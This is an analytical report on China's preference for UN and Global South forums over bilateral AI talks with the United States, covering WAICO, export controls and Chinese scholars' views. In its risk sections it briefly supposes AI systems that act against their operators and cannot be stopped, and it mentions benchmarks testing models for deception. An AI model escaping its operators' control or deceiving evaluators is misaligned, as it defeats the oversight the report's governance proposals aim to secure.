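# China's preference for UN and Global South forums over bilateral AI talks with the United States

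## The two routes and the people who argue about them

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has argued that countries should govern artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the United Nations, and that developing countries should receive training and technology. In July 2026 it added an intergovernmental body that it had designed, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Chinese and American officials have also met to discuss AI since 2023, and companies in their two countries build nearly all the most capable systems. People disagree about which of these efforts deserves more weight, which should come first, and which dangers each should address.

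China prefers to work through the UN but is also open to talks with Washington. On 28 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI and, in the same answer, asked for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

Two statements from 2026 show where the disagreement lies. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank, argued in an essay that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to bring the world to an effective system of governance. The essay is included in a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In July, at the announcement of WAICO, UN Secretary-General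 António Guterres said that a handful of countries cannot govern the technology. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported both this remark and President Xi Jinping's description of WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Both claims could be true, because the world may need these two governments to start the process even if they lack the standing to complete it alone.

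### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The Global South, as Chinese documents use the phrase, means the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. AI capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and models they need to use and govern AI. In July 2026, for example, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

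The UN route is AI diplomacy through UN resolutions, panels and meetings open to all member states. The bilateral channel consists of official talks about AI between the Chinese and US governments alone. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is neither. Its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but it is an independent organization, and China Economic Review places it outside the UN system.

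In direct risk reduction, two governments use contact points, shared tests and agreed red lines that neither will cross to make accidents, misuse or misread signals less likely. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series, has brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote a statement from the series in which participants call on governments to define red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of an AI system.

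### Four kinds of risk

Misuse by non-state actors means criminals or terrorists using a capable model to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that addressing this was the purpose of the talks. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, named the same danger that week. The first remedy seems bilateral, since each government can press its own developers to test models before release. But once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the attacker and the victim may both live in third countries, whose police and regulators need to know what to look for.

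Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Here too, a few companies in two countries hold the relevant knowledge. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in November he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Yet Chinese leaders have never treated the danger as a matter for the two countries alone. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a US institute that campaigns for international limits on AI development, quotes China's UN ambassador telling the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". It also quotes Xi on loss of control before an international audience in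 Shanghai in July 2026.

The risk of military accidents is the clearest argument for the bilateral channel. Xiao warned that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, and a UN resolution would not help an officer who has minutes to decide how to respond. After the two presidents met in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Even on this issue, Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, favors a wider forum. He wants to extend the existing understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then bring it into the UN.

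Unequal access is the risk that most of the world will depend on AI that it can neither afford nor shape. In a July speech, Xi warned that it could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). At WAICO's first meeting, an Iranian diplomat asked for affordable computing power and models for all countries and blamed "unilateral coercive measures" for widening the gap, Tehran Times reported in *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The United States and China cannot settle this between themselves, though the United States can make it better or worse through its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

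Chinese official documents list unequal access as an AI risk, but many Western safety researchers would not, and this difference explains much of the dispute. People who see exclusion as the central failure of AI governance will find a two-country channel inadequate however well it works, while those who fear loss of control most will be impatient with a forum that spends most of its time on training courses.

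### Chronology, October 2023 to December 2026

The Chinese and American governments count their meetings differently. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry described an exchange during the September 2026 trade consultations as the first AI dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) therefore mentions a promised "next round" in November, whereas the US administration spoke of inaugural talks. The White House also calls the China-US AI Dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said only that officials had talked at a technical level and that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

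WAICO began with 29 signatories and later had 38. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It is less certain whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian report on Moscow's accession, gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, but that date may apply only to the decree.

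The two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules again. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) covers both events.

| Date | Forum | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2023 | Chinese proposal | China publishes the Global AI Governance Initiative, its statement of principles | MIRI |
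| November 2023 | Other multilateral | China and the US sign the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on frontier AI | MIRI |
| 21 March 2024 | UN | General Assembly adopts a US-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Resolution 78/265 |
| May 2024 | Bilateral | The two governments hold official talks on AI | *China-US launch AI dialogue* |
| 1 July 2024 | UN | General Assembly adopts a China-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building | Resolution 78/311 |
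| November 2024 | Bilateral | Xi and President Biden agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons | MIRI |
| 26 July 2025 | Chinese proposal | China publishes the Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes WAICO | MIRI |
| 26 August 2025 | UN | General Assembly sets up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI | Resolution 79/325 |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Bilateral | President Trump visits China; the two sides agree to start an AI dialogue | *China-US launch AI dialogue* |
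| 16 July 2026 | WAICO | 29 countries sign the founding agreement in Shanghai | Xinhua |
| September 2026 | Bilateral | Officials discuss AI within the trade consultations | Global Times |
| 26 September 2026 | Bilateral | After Xi's state visit, Beijing announces the AI dialogue and an AI incident channel | Xinhua |
| 6 November 2026 | WAICO | China's legislature ratifies the agreement | Xinhua |
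| 10 November 2026 | Bilateral | Rubio reports technical-level talks and no result to announce | IANS |
| 16 November 2026 | US export controls | US Commerce Department restricts remote access to advanced chips | Global Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Bilateral | Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen; Xi asks for coordination on AI safety risks | Global Times |
| November 2026 | WAICO | Member states hold a first meeting in Beijing | Tehran Times |
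| Mid-December 2026 | Bilateral | Xi and Trump due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | AsiaOne |

### Who speaks in China

The Foreign Ministry wrote the 2023 initiative, and its minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement. On 4 November he invited the Mekong countries to join WAICO and warned them against exclusive "small circles", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for new 'golden decade' of Lancang-Mekong cooperation* (2026). The ministry's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, works on both routes. Before the May summit he urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". In a November article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, he invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The Commerce Ministry also matters because the September exchange took place inside trade talks,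 and on the American side the Treasury Secretary speaks most about AI with China. Trade officials therefore handle part of the bilateral work, with tariffs and chips on the same agenda.

The state research institutes rank below the ministries. CICIR is one of China's oldest and most respected foreign policy think tanks. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) covers a much wider range of subjects. At Davos in January 2026, one of its programme directors, Zhao Hai, called for reviving the Track 1 dialogue.

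University centres supply most of the detailed proposals. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, led by former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, employs Xiao and Sun. Cai Cuihong is deputy director of a centre on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. Wu Xinbo, dean of Fudan's Institute of International Studies, comments on US relations in the state press.

Several of these people are also involved in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, traced its origins through dozens of interviews. It debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research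 groups under the industry ministry, and its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. At the time of the study, it mainly represented China abroad and did not test frontier models itself, although some members did. Its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Zeng Yi, all of whom have warned publicly of catastrophic risk.

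Singer and colleagues found the founders' claim to government support credible but the exact relationship unclear. They suspected that the leadership backed the association mostly to take part in global discussions, and less because it worried about catastrophe. The association complicates the division into two routes because it has official backing and exists to discuss frontier risk outside the UN with many countries, of which the United States is only one.

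### How to read them

Academics are a main channel for policy ideas in China, and many advise senior leaders. University presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national ones. A scholar who thinks a leader's initiative neglects the real danger will seldom say so directly. Any disagreement shows in what the scholar calls urgent and in which proposals are worked out in detail rather than given a polite mention. CICIR's claim that only two countries can lead is in tension with the official line that every nation needs a seat, but CICIR did not necessarily mean it as a rebuke.

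However, writers sometimes mean the respectful sentence. In her May 2026 essay, Cai sets out what China and the United States could exchange, from incident reports to methods of testing models, and then insists that AI governance must not become a closed club and must include the Global South. She also writes that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that Washington defines alone. Both conditions limit what a deal between two powers may decide.

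Publication dates help show whether people recommended dialogue out of conviction or because it was convenient. Xiao, Sun, Cai and CICIR all published between 11 and 14 May 2026, around Trump's visit. The People's Daily itself had described AI safety as a shared challenge just before the summit, so recommending dialogue that week took no courage. Zhao's appeal in January is better evidence of independent pressure. So is Xiao's April 2025 article on rebuilding trust to address existential risks, which appeared more than a year before the two governments agreed to talk.

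Official wording also needs careful reading. After the September summit, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Foreign Ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the American wording. The ministry neither agreed nor refused, and Beijing kept saying "artificial intelligence".

The language of a source can also mislead readers. Xiao's 2025 article appeared in English, as did Fu Ying's announcement of CnAISDA in a Hong Kong newspaper. People writing for foreigners may emphasize shared danger and leave out points they would make at home, though this should be checked case by case. CnAISDA's English name, for example, puts safety before development and calls it an association, while its Chinese name puts development first and describes a research network. The word *anquan* in the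 Chinese name means both safety and security, so a sentence about "AI safety" may concern runaway systems, hostile states or forbidden political content.

Collections of translated quotations have their own selection bias. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledge extreme risks and say they did not aim to be comprehensive. MIRI gathered what it calls promising signals. Such lists prove that senior Chinese figures have voiced these fears in public, but they cannot show how much the fears influence the same officials' decisions about growth, chips or Taiwan.

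## The case for putting the United Nations and the Global South first

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. International Business Times highlighted its call for "equal rights" in developing AI, which has remained central to China's position. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed these rights for all countries "regardless of their size, strength, or social system" in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

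Chinese officials and scholars have since built on this with four claims. They argue that rules for a technology that affects everyone need everyone's consent. They also say that the pressing harm for most countries is exclusion from AI, so widening access is part of making AI safe. Their third claim is that rules written by two powers or a group of Western allies would bind people who had no say in them. Finally, they argue that Washington would set the terms of bilateral talks, since it restricts Chinese AI while asking for safety talks. These claims are independent, and some are stronger than others.

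Three senior academics discussed many of these points in a conversation on the theory page of the People's Daily, which the newsletter Tracking People's Daily covered in English as *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. The conversation probably appeared between March and June 2026, since the same edition of the paper carried an article on a law passed in March and due to take effect on 1 July. The speakers were Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Tang Shiqi, who heads the School of International Studies at Peking University, and Song Guoyou of Fudan's Institute of International Studies. All three want a framework centred on the UN, but none of them sounds confident of getting one. Xue pointed out that governments reached consensus on climate change while relations among them were fairly good, whereas AI took off as those relations were getting worse, so the countries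 at the core of any agreement are competitors. In the newsletter's reading, the three see little room at present for a grand bargain among the great powers. Their support for the UN therefore rests partly on doubts about that alternative.

### Consent and compliance

The Chinese government's fullest account of why consent matters is *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper that the State Council Information Office published on 17 June 2026. The paper covers the whole international order and gives AI only a few paragraphs, but its reasoning also applies to AI. When all countries take part as equals, they come to trust the process and therefore recognize the rules it produces, and those rules have a firm legal basis. The UN has grown from 51 founding members to 193, so no other body can claim as much consent.

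There is also a practical reason to include every country. Xue told the People's Daily that a technical vulnerability in one country can set off a chain reaction around the world, so countries cannot each attend only to their own safety. He wants them to develop safety technology together, write common standards and coordinate their response to emergencies. A government that had helped to write such standards would presumably be more willing to pay for enforcing them than one that had no part in writing them.

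But Xue's own account gives little reason to expect legitimacy to bring compliance. In a separate interview with the People's Daily at the end of July 2026, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, he said that a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure will face moral condemnation from the international community. He mentioned no other penalty. General Assembly resolutions do not bind member states, so there may be no other penalty for ignoring most of what the UN might decide about AI.

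In the white paper, the government concedes that multilateral agendas are often "discussed but undecided, or decided but not implemented", and blames countries that shirk their obligations. It also reports slow or negative progress on nearly 80 percent of the assessable targets in the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which every UN member adopted in 2015. This shows that most of the work remains after universal agreement, although it does not prove that governments ignore what they sign, since some of the shortfall comes from war, debt and lack of money.

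A rule about testing frontier models would depend on the United States and China, where nearly all the companies that have to obey it are based. If either government declined to enforce it, the other 191 UN members could embarrass that government but could not enforce the rule in its place. The procedure China prefers makes this worse. The 2023 initiative calls for "consensus-based decision-making" and a gradual approach. Consensus protects small states from large ones, but it also lets any large state, including the United States, hold up a rule it dislikes.

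Song raised a different difficulty, which is that some countries with less developed AI are not very enthusiastic about building a global system. He said they have not yet felt the technology's impact, understand little of its opportunities and risks, and have no urgent wish to take part. This admission damages a case that rests on what those countries want. If a government signs a text on AI because China asked it to, and nobody in its ministries has studied the matter, its signature adds a supporter but little legitimacy. Song's remedy is to strengthen these countries' skills and institutions, so the argument from consent depends on first improving their access to AI.

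Interest may be growing. More than 70 countries and international organizations sent representatives to a briefing by China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, in New York on 31 July 2026, according to China Daily (2026). Fu told them the UN was the "main channel and the main platform" for governing AI. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, had also called the UN the main channel at a UN meeting on 6 July, in *Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides" at the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

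Xue complains that the world already has plenty of channels. The UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly rich countries) and others write guidelines, and individual countries add their own standards. These overlap and sometimes conflict, leaving governments with what he calls a "maze of rules" that costs a lot to follow and achieves little. His argument could support giving the UN a coordinating role, but it could equally count against founding another organization, as China did a few months later with WAICO. In the July interview, Xue called it a complete misconception that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. He said the UN has the legitimacy and the power to convene, while WAICO turns ideas into action. Fu likewise said that WAICO would complement the UN's work. WAICO will make the rules easier for a small ministry to navigate only if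 it applies rules made elsewhere and adds few of its own.

### Exclusion as a safety problem

At Fu's briefing, the Zambian diplomat Moses Jeres said that computing power is the main constraint for most African countries. They have the ambition and the talent, he said, but lack access to infrastructure, good data and comparable standards. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said developing countries need the data, models, tools and technical support to build and adapt AI themselves, not just finished products. In the July interview, Xue's interviewer recalled an Ethiopian delegate in Shanghai who valued Chinese AI because it could handle Amharic, which the interviewer said has over 100 million users.

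China has made this its distinguishing theme. According to a Singaporean study, *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025), at the Paris AI summit of February 2025 the United States put freedom for frontier development first, the European Union concentrated on regulation, and China stressed equitable rights to develop AI. Fu made the same appeal in May 2026 to a group of countries convened by China at the UN, saying that people everywhere should share equally in AI's "digital dividends", Xinhua reported.

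The argument so far has not connected access to safety. The July 2025 Action Plan mostly implies the missing steps. A health ministry without engineers or computers cannot check a diagnostic system before its hospitals use it. It has to trust the supplier, and it has no fallback if the supplier changes or withdraws the product. In an essay on China's vision of global AI governance, Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2025) of Peking University describe this as a growing risk of technological dependency. So a country needs some technical capacity of its own before it can govern AI at all. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, accordingly lists "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries would accept one another's tests, among the forms that capacity-building should take.

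The case for putting the United Nations and the Global South first is persuasive for ordinary harms. A medical model that performs badly in Amharic is unsafe in Ethiopia, however well it scores in English, and somebody has to be able to find that out.

The effect of wider access on catastrophic risk depends on the kind of access. Training officials and setting up weather-warning systems will not produce new frontier developers. Xue himself thinks that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to build large models, and he expects other countries to innovate by applying them. Such help also does nothing to restrain existing developers, so it neither raises nor lowers the risk that a company in California or Hangzhou loses control of its most advanced system.

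Open models are more troubling. In the 2023 initiative, China called for making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms, and Chinese commentators count this among their country's main contributions. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* includes an analysis by a Chinese research institute, which praises companies for releasing the Qwen and DeepSeek models worldwide without geopolitical conditions. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without paying a foreign supplier or fearing that the supplier will cut them off, so open models address the worry about dependency very well. But criminals can download them too, skilled users can often remove their safeguards, and developers cannot recall them.

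Chinese officials know that openness carries risks. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, told a UN meeting in Xi'an that innovation and openness are in AI's DNA, and a few minutes later that some models are reportedly capable of attacking critical infrastructure (*Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs*, 2026). He did not explain how the two remarks fit together. The Action Plan goes a little further. It limits the free flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources and calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. It does not define "sensitive", although a definition would settle most of the argument over what can be shared.

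Defenders also gain from open models. A bank in Lusaka could use one to look for security flaws in its own software before a thief does. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the model and on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find. None of the Chinese officials offers an estimate, and until somebody does, the claim that access is part of safety remains unproven for misuse. The claim is sound for everyday failures and has little bearing on loss of control.

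The official texts address the graver dangers, but only briefly. Safety is the main subject of one of the Action Plan's thirteen points. In his speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026, Xi presented four "observations", on open innovation, security, respect for different civilizations, and global governance (Xi 2026, *Full text*). Under security, he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always remain under human control, and near the end of the speech he returned to the need to "forestall loss of control". He did not say what any country should do about a model that its developer could not control.

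If exclusion is the pressing harm, China's remedies also look rather small. Xi's 5,000 training places come to about a thousand a year for the whole developing world. China has separately promised to bring 50,000 women to the country for training and exchanges over a similar five-year period, according to the white paper. Xi also offered to set up centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. None of these directly supplies the computing power that Jeres asked for. However, several Chinese ministries issued a plan on the same day that includes better access to computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Jeres called the undertakings on computing made in Shanghai "of real consequence".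 Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as a whole as a balancing act between global ambition and financial restraint.

### Equality among states

Most of the official statements against exclusive groups seem aimed at Western ones. In 2023 the Foreign Ministry opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and in the white paper the government insists that a select few developed nations cannot dominate global governance. Xue argues more broadly that a few technologically powerful countries must not have the final say, which applies to China as well. He does not extend this argument to a deal between Beijing and Washington, but it clearly applies, because two governments could settle matters for everyone else.

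If the United States and China agreed to stop their companies from publishing any model above a certain level of ability, a Kenyan firm that had built its business on free Chinese models would lose its next upgrade, and nobody would have consulted Kenya. Even if there were excellent safety reasons for the agreement, the Kenyan government would have a fair complaint, and it might reasonably suspect that the two countries had also protected their own sales.

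But much of what the two governments might agree on would not bind other countries in this way. If they promise to call each other after a serious accident, Kenya becomes a little safer and loses nothing. The two militaries can also keep humans in charge of their own weapons without consulting the General Assembly. The equality objection is therefore strong against rules on who may build, sell or release AI, but weak against the contact points and warnings that make up a large part of direct risk reduction. Chinese officials rarely make this distinction in their speeches about multilateralism, although their government's conduct in 2026 is consistent with it.

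The 2023 initiative gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI. Sun Xiaobo went further in Xi'an and asked for equal participation, decision-making and benefits. An equal right to develop AI would require no concession from China and would help it against American restrictions, but an equal share in decisions could constrain it considerably, because other countries might want to limit what Chinese laboratories build. Neither the initiative nor the Action Plan offers foreign governments a right to inspect those laboratories, and both put respect for national sovereignty near the top. As things stand, the Global South would have much more say over how it receives AI than over how the two leading countries make it.

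Tang asks for more in the People's Daily discussion. He wants a fair allocation of seats, so that developing countries can influence the direction of AI itself. He also warns leading AI countries against using cloud services and ready-trained models to export systems that carry a particular set of values and create new forms of dependency. He names no country, and his warning would seem to apply as much to a Chinese model that avoids subjects Beijing considers sensitive as to an American one.

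Some supporters of the UN route cite precedents that lacked universal membership. Harvey Dzodin, of the Center for China and Globalization, praised China's proposals in *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025), a China Daily column that the Shanghai Municipal Information Office republished. His model is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. CERN shows that a group with varied politics can share expensive science by consensus. But it began as a small club that outsiders joined later, an approach that the argument from equality is supposed to rule out.

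### Export controls and distrust

The United States imposed export controls on advanced chips and the machines for making them in October 2022. The controls also apply to many foreign companies that use American technology. Washington tightened them on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi launched his initiative. The initiative's text does not name the United States, but it clearly refers to these controls when it opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

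The complaint has since become sharper. In the white paper, the government attacks countries that build "small yards with high walls", a play on an American phrase for strict controls on a few sensitive technologies, and says they stretch national security to hold back others' progress. Xi applied the point to AI in his WAIC speech, where he opposed overstretching national security and placing one country's security above that of others. He said this under the heading of security, directly after calling for human control of AI, so he seems to see the controls themselves as a security problem.

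Xue told the People's Daily that decoupling and technology blockades have damaged once-close research networks and weakened the trust that cooperation on AI needs. Xiao Qian has argued for years for talks with Washington about extreme risks, but she also writes in *China's vision for global AI governance*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, that AI governance should not become an instrument of technological containment.

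A Chinese official preparing for safety talks might expect the Americans to ask what Chinese laboratories have learned about their models' most dangerous abilities. An honest answer would help both sides prevent an accident, but it would also show Washington how far China has got and perhaps which companies to restrict next. The US government would both receive the information and write the controls, and China has no comparable hold over American developers. This would be less of a problem in a UN forum, where Washington has one of 193 votes and many other members also resent the restrictions. The new chip rules issued just before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 can only have strengthened Chinese suspicion.

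This is a convincing reason to be careful about terms, but a much less convincing reason to prefer the UN. The controls apply wherever Chinese diplomats negotiate, and the General Assembly cannot grant chip licences. Only the American government can relax the controls, so a Chinese government that wants relief has to talk to Washington anyway.

American officials also distrust China. They defend the controls as a way to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, and some also see them as a safety measure. According to a Reuters report that Pekingnology cites, the State Department has ordered a worldwide campaign to draw attention to what it calls widespread theft from American AI laboratories by Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Americans who believe the accusation will hear China's appeals for open technology as a request for what they are trying to protect.

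When asked in his July interview whether any country besides China had made comparable declarations or taken comparable action, Xue replied that several international organizations had, but few countries. His only comment on the United States was that there was "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present", which made Chinese leadership all the more important. In context, this is a judgement about who will lead and pay for global cooperation on AI, though it could easily be mistaken for a dismissal of bilateral talks. The press was already reporting plans for talks in September when Xue made the comment.

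The scholars who favour the UN also accept a role for talks with Washington. In the People's Daily, Xue urged China to participate actively in bilateral dialogues alongside the UN process. Song called bilateral and small-group cooperation a useful supplement, more targeted and flexible than multilateral cooperation, and listed joint control of military AI among the subjects to tackle first. Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 WAIC that China was promoting both multilateral and bilateral cooperation (Wang and Gong, 2025, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*). Song's word "supplement", however, implies that talks between two governments should feed into a wider framework and should not settle its contents in advance.

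### What China stands to gain

A less generous reading is that China prefers the UN because it does well there. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members belong to the Global South. According to the white paper, China is the main trading partner of more than 160 countries and regions and pays over a fifth of the UN's regular budget. In bilateral talks China would face a country with better chips on its own, while at the UN it has many friendly countries on its side.

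China also has commercial reasons to prefer these forums. A ministry that learns to use AI on Chinese models, with help from Chinese engineers, will probably keep buying from Chinese firms. In the Action Plan, China calls for a unified system of standards for computing power, and Xi told WAIC that countries should align their technical standards. Those who write such standards tend to write ones that their own products already meet. A UN norm against unilateral coercive measures would not lift the chip controls, but it would help China describe them as a breach of international good conduct. A commentator below Tracking People's Daily's translation guesses that China may prefer the UN because it fears the United States will win the AI race.

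When the interviewer asked what China's AI sector would gain from helping other countries, Xue said, "The benefits flow both ways." Chinese companies may go abroad to install systems and build infrastructure, and if they do so on market terms, they will grow. The countries they work in may also find new uses for AI that improve China's own AI industry. On this view, mutual gain is a reason to expect the help to last, since governments tend to cut charity when money is short.

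This is a good reply as far as it goes. Profiting from an argument does not make it false, and the United States has its own commercial plans. Dzodin describes an American programme to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and standards. Zambia is entitled to compare the two offers and take the better one, or parts of both.

The reply is weaker where China's gain conflicts with the other country's safety. A company that hopes to sell a system to a health ministry has little reason to train the ministry's staff to reject it. A government that wants its firms' models to spread may be slow to decide that one of them is too dangerous to publish. The same conflicts arise with medicines and aircraft, where buyers want an inspector whom the seller does not pay. Song advised developing countries not to wait, depend or ask, but to build their own strength through the UN and groupings such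 as BRICS.

Ahmad's request at the July briefing, that developing countries have what they need to build and adapt AI for themselves, gives a practical way to judge the results. If officials trained in China can only operate a Chinese model, China has gained a customer. China has helped them to govern AI if they can later test the model, decide it is inadequate and buy another.

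## The case that the gravest risks need direct talks with Washington

China and the United States held one round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, then none for more than two years, while Chinese diplomats were winning votes at the General Assembly and designing WAICO. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Foreign Policy, 31 August), calls this gap remarkable for the world's two leading AI powers. She is one of several Chinese scholars and former officials who consider direct talks indispensable because the worst accidents would begin in one of these two countries and might look like an attack to the other.

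### Where they stand on the UN

Xiao has written the most on the subject. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, she dismissed a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries as unrealistic and asked them to work in narrow areas where they clearly share a risk. She published a second essay the next day, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026). She does not criticise the UN route there or in Foreign Policy. She mentions WAICO once, to say that some people in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains. Her doubts about a sweeping framework between two countries might apply even more strongly to one among the UN's 193 members, but she does not say so.

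CICIR comes closer to a criticism, though only by implication. Its May essay, *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), holds that only China and the United States can move the world towards an effective framework, which would mean that the UN cannot do so without them. A research group at CICIR's Institute of American Studies wrote the essay, and AI is one item in a much wider argument. The group believes that the post-Cold War liberal order has collapsed and that nothing has yet replaced it. Earlier changes of this kind often brought war, so it thinks peace depends on how Beijing and Washington get along. Its claim about AI therefore seems to rest as much on a theory of great powers as on anything special about the technology.

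At Davos on 21 January, Zhao Hai of CASS called for China and the United States to re-establish "government-to-government and people-to-people talks" on regulating AI, according to *Panelists*, a China Daily report (Zhao Huanxin, 2026). He did not mention the UN route in the reported remarks, but this omission proves little because the panel was about relations between the two countries.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, does not criticise the UN route either. In Paris in 2025, when the prospects looked bleak, she asked China and the United States to tackle catastrophic AI risks together, Zhao Ziwen reported in the South China Morning Post article *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*. She urged cooperation on such risks again at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. According to *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* (2026), she sees an opening for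 China both to strengthen solidarity with the Global South and to steady relations among the major powers.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi took a similar line at the same conference, defending the UN as imperfect but more universal than anything else and objecting to a few countries monopolising power. He also met Rubio on the sidelines, and the two agreed to strengthen dialogue, according to Wang Yanlin (2026) in *Daily Buzz*.

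None of these five tells Beijing to give up the UN. Those who press for direct talks explain why the two governments must hold them, but mostly don't say why a forum open to everyone could not do the same job.

### What a universal forum lacks

The simplest argument for direct talks is that most governments have no frontier AI developer they can give orders to. Xiao writes that decisions made in Beijing and Washington will shape the risks everyone else faces. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote to the country's critical infrastructure operators in spring 2026, when the American company Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its cyberattack capabilities. The agency asked the operators' boards to reassess their defences. Singapore could prepare for such models but could not require Anthropic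 to test, delay or withdraw one.

The two governments have this power over their developers but not always the knowledge to use it. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety researchers understand the most advanced systems, while officials make policy and manage national crises. One of China's main state-backed testing bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark only in February 2026. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. Chinese and American officials meeting that spring might therefore have had few test results to compare.

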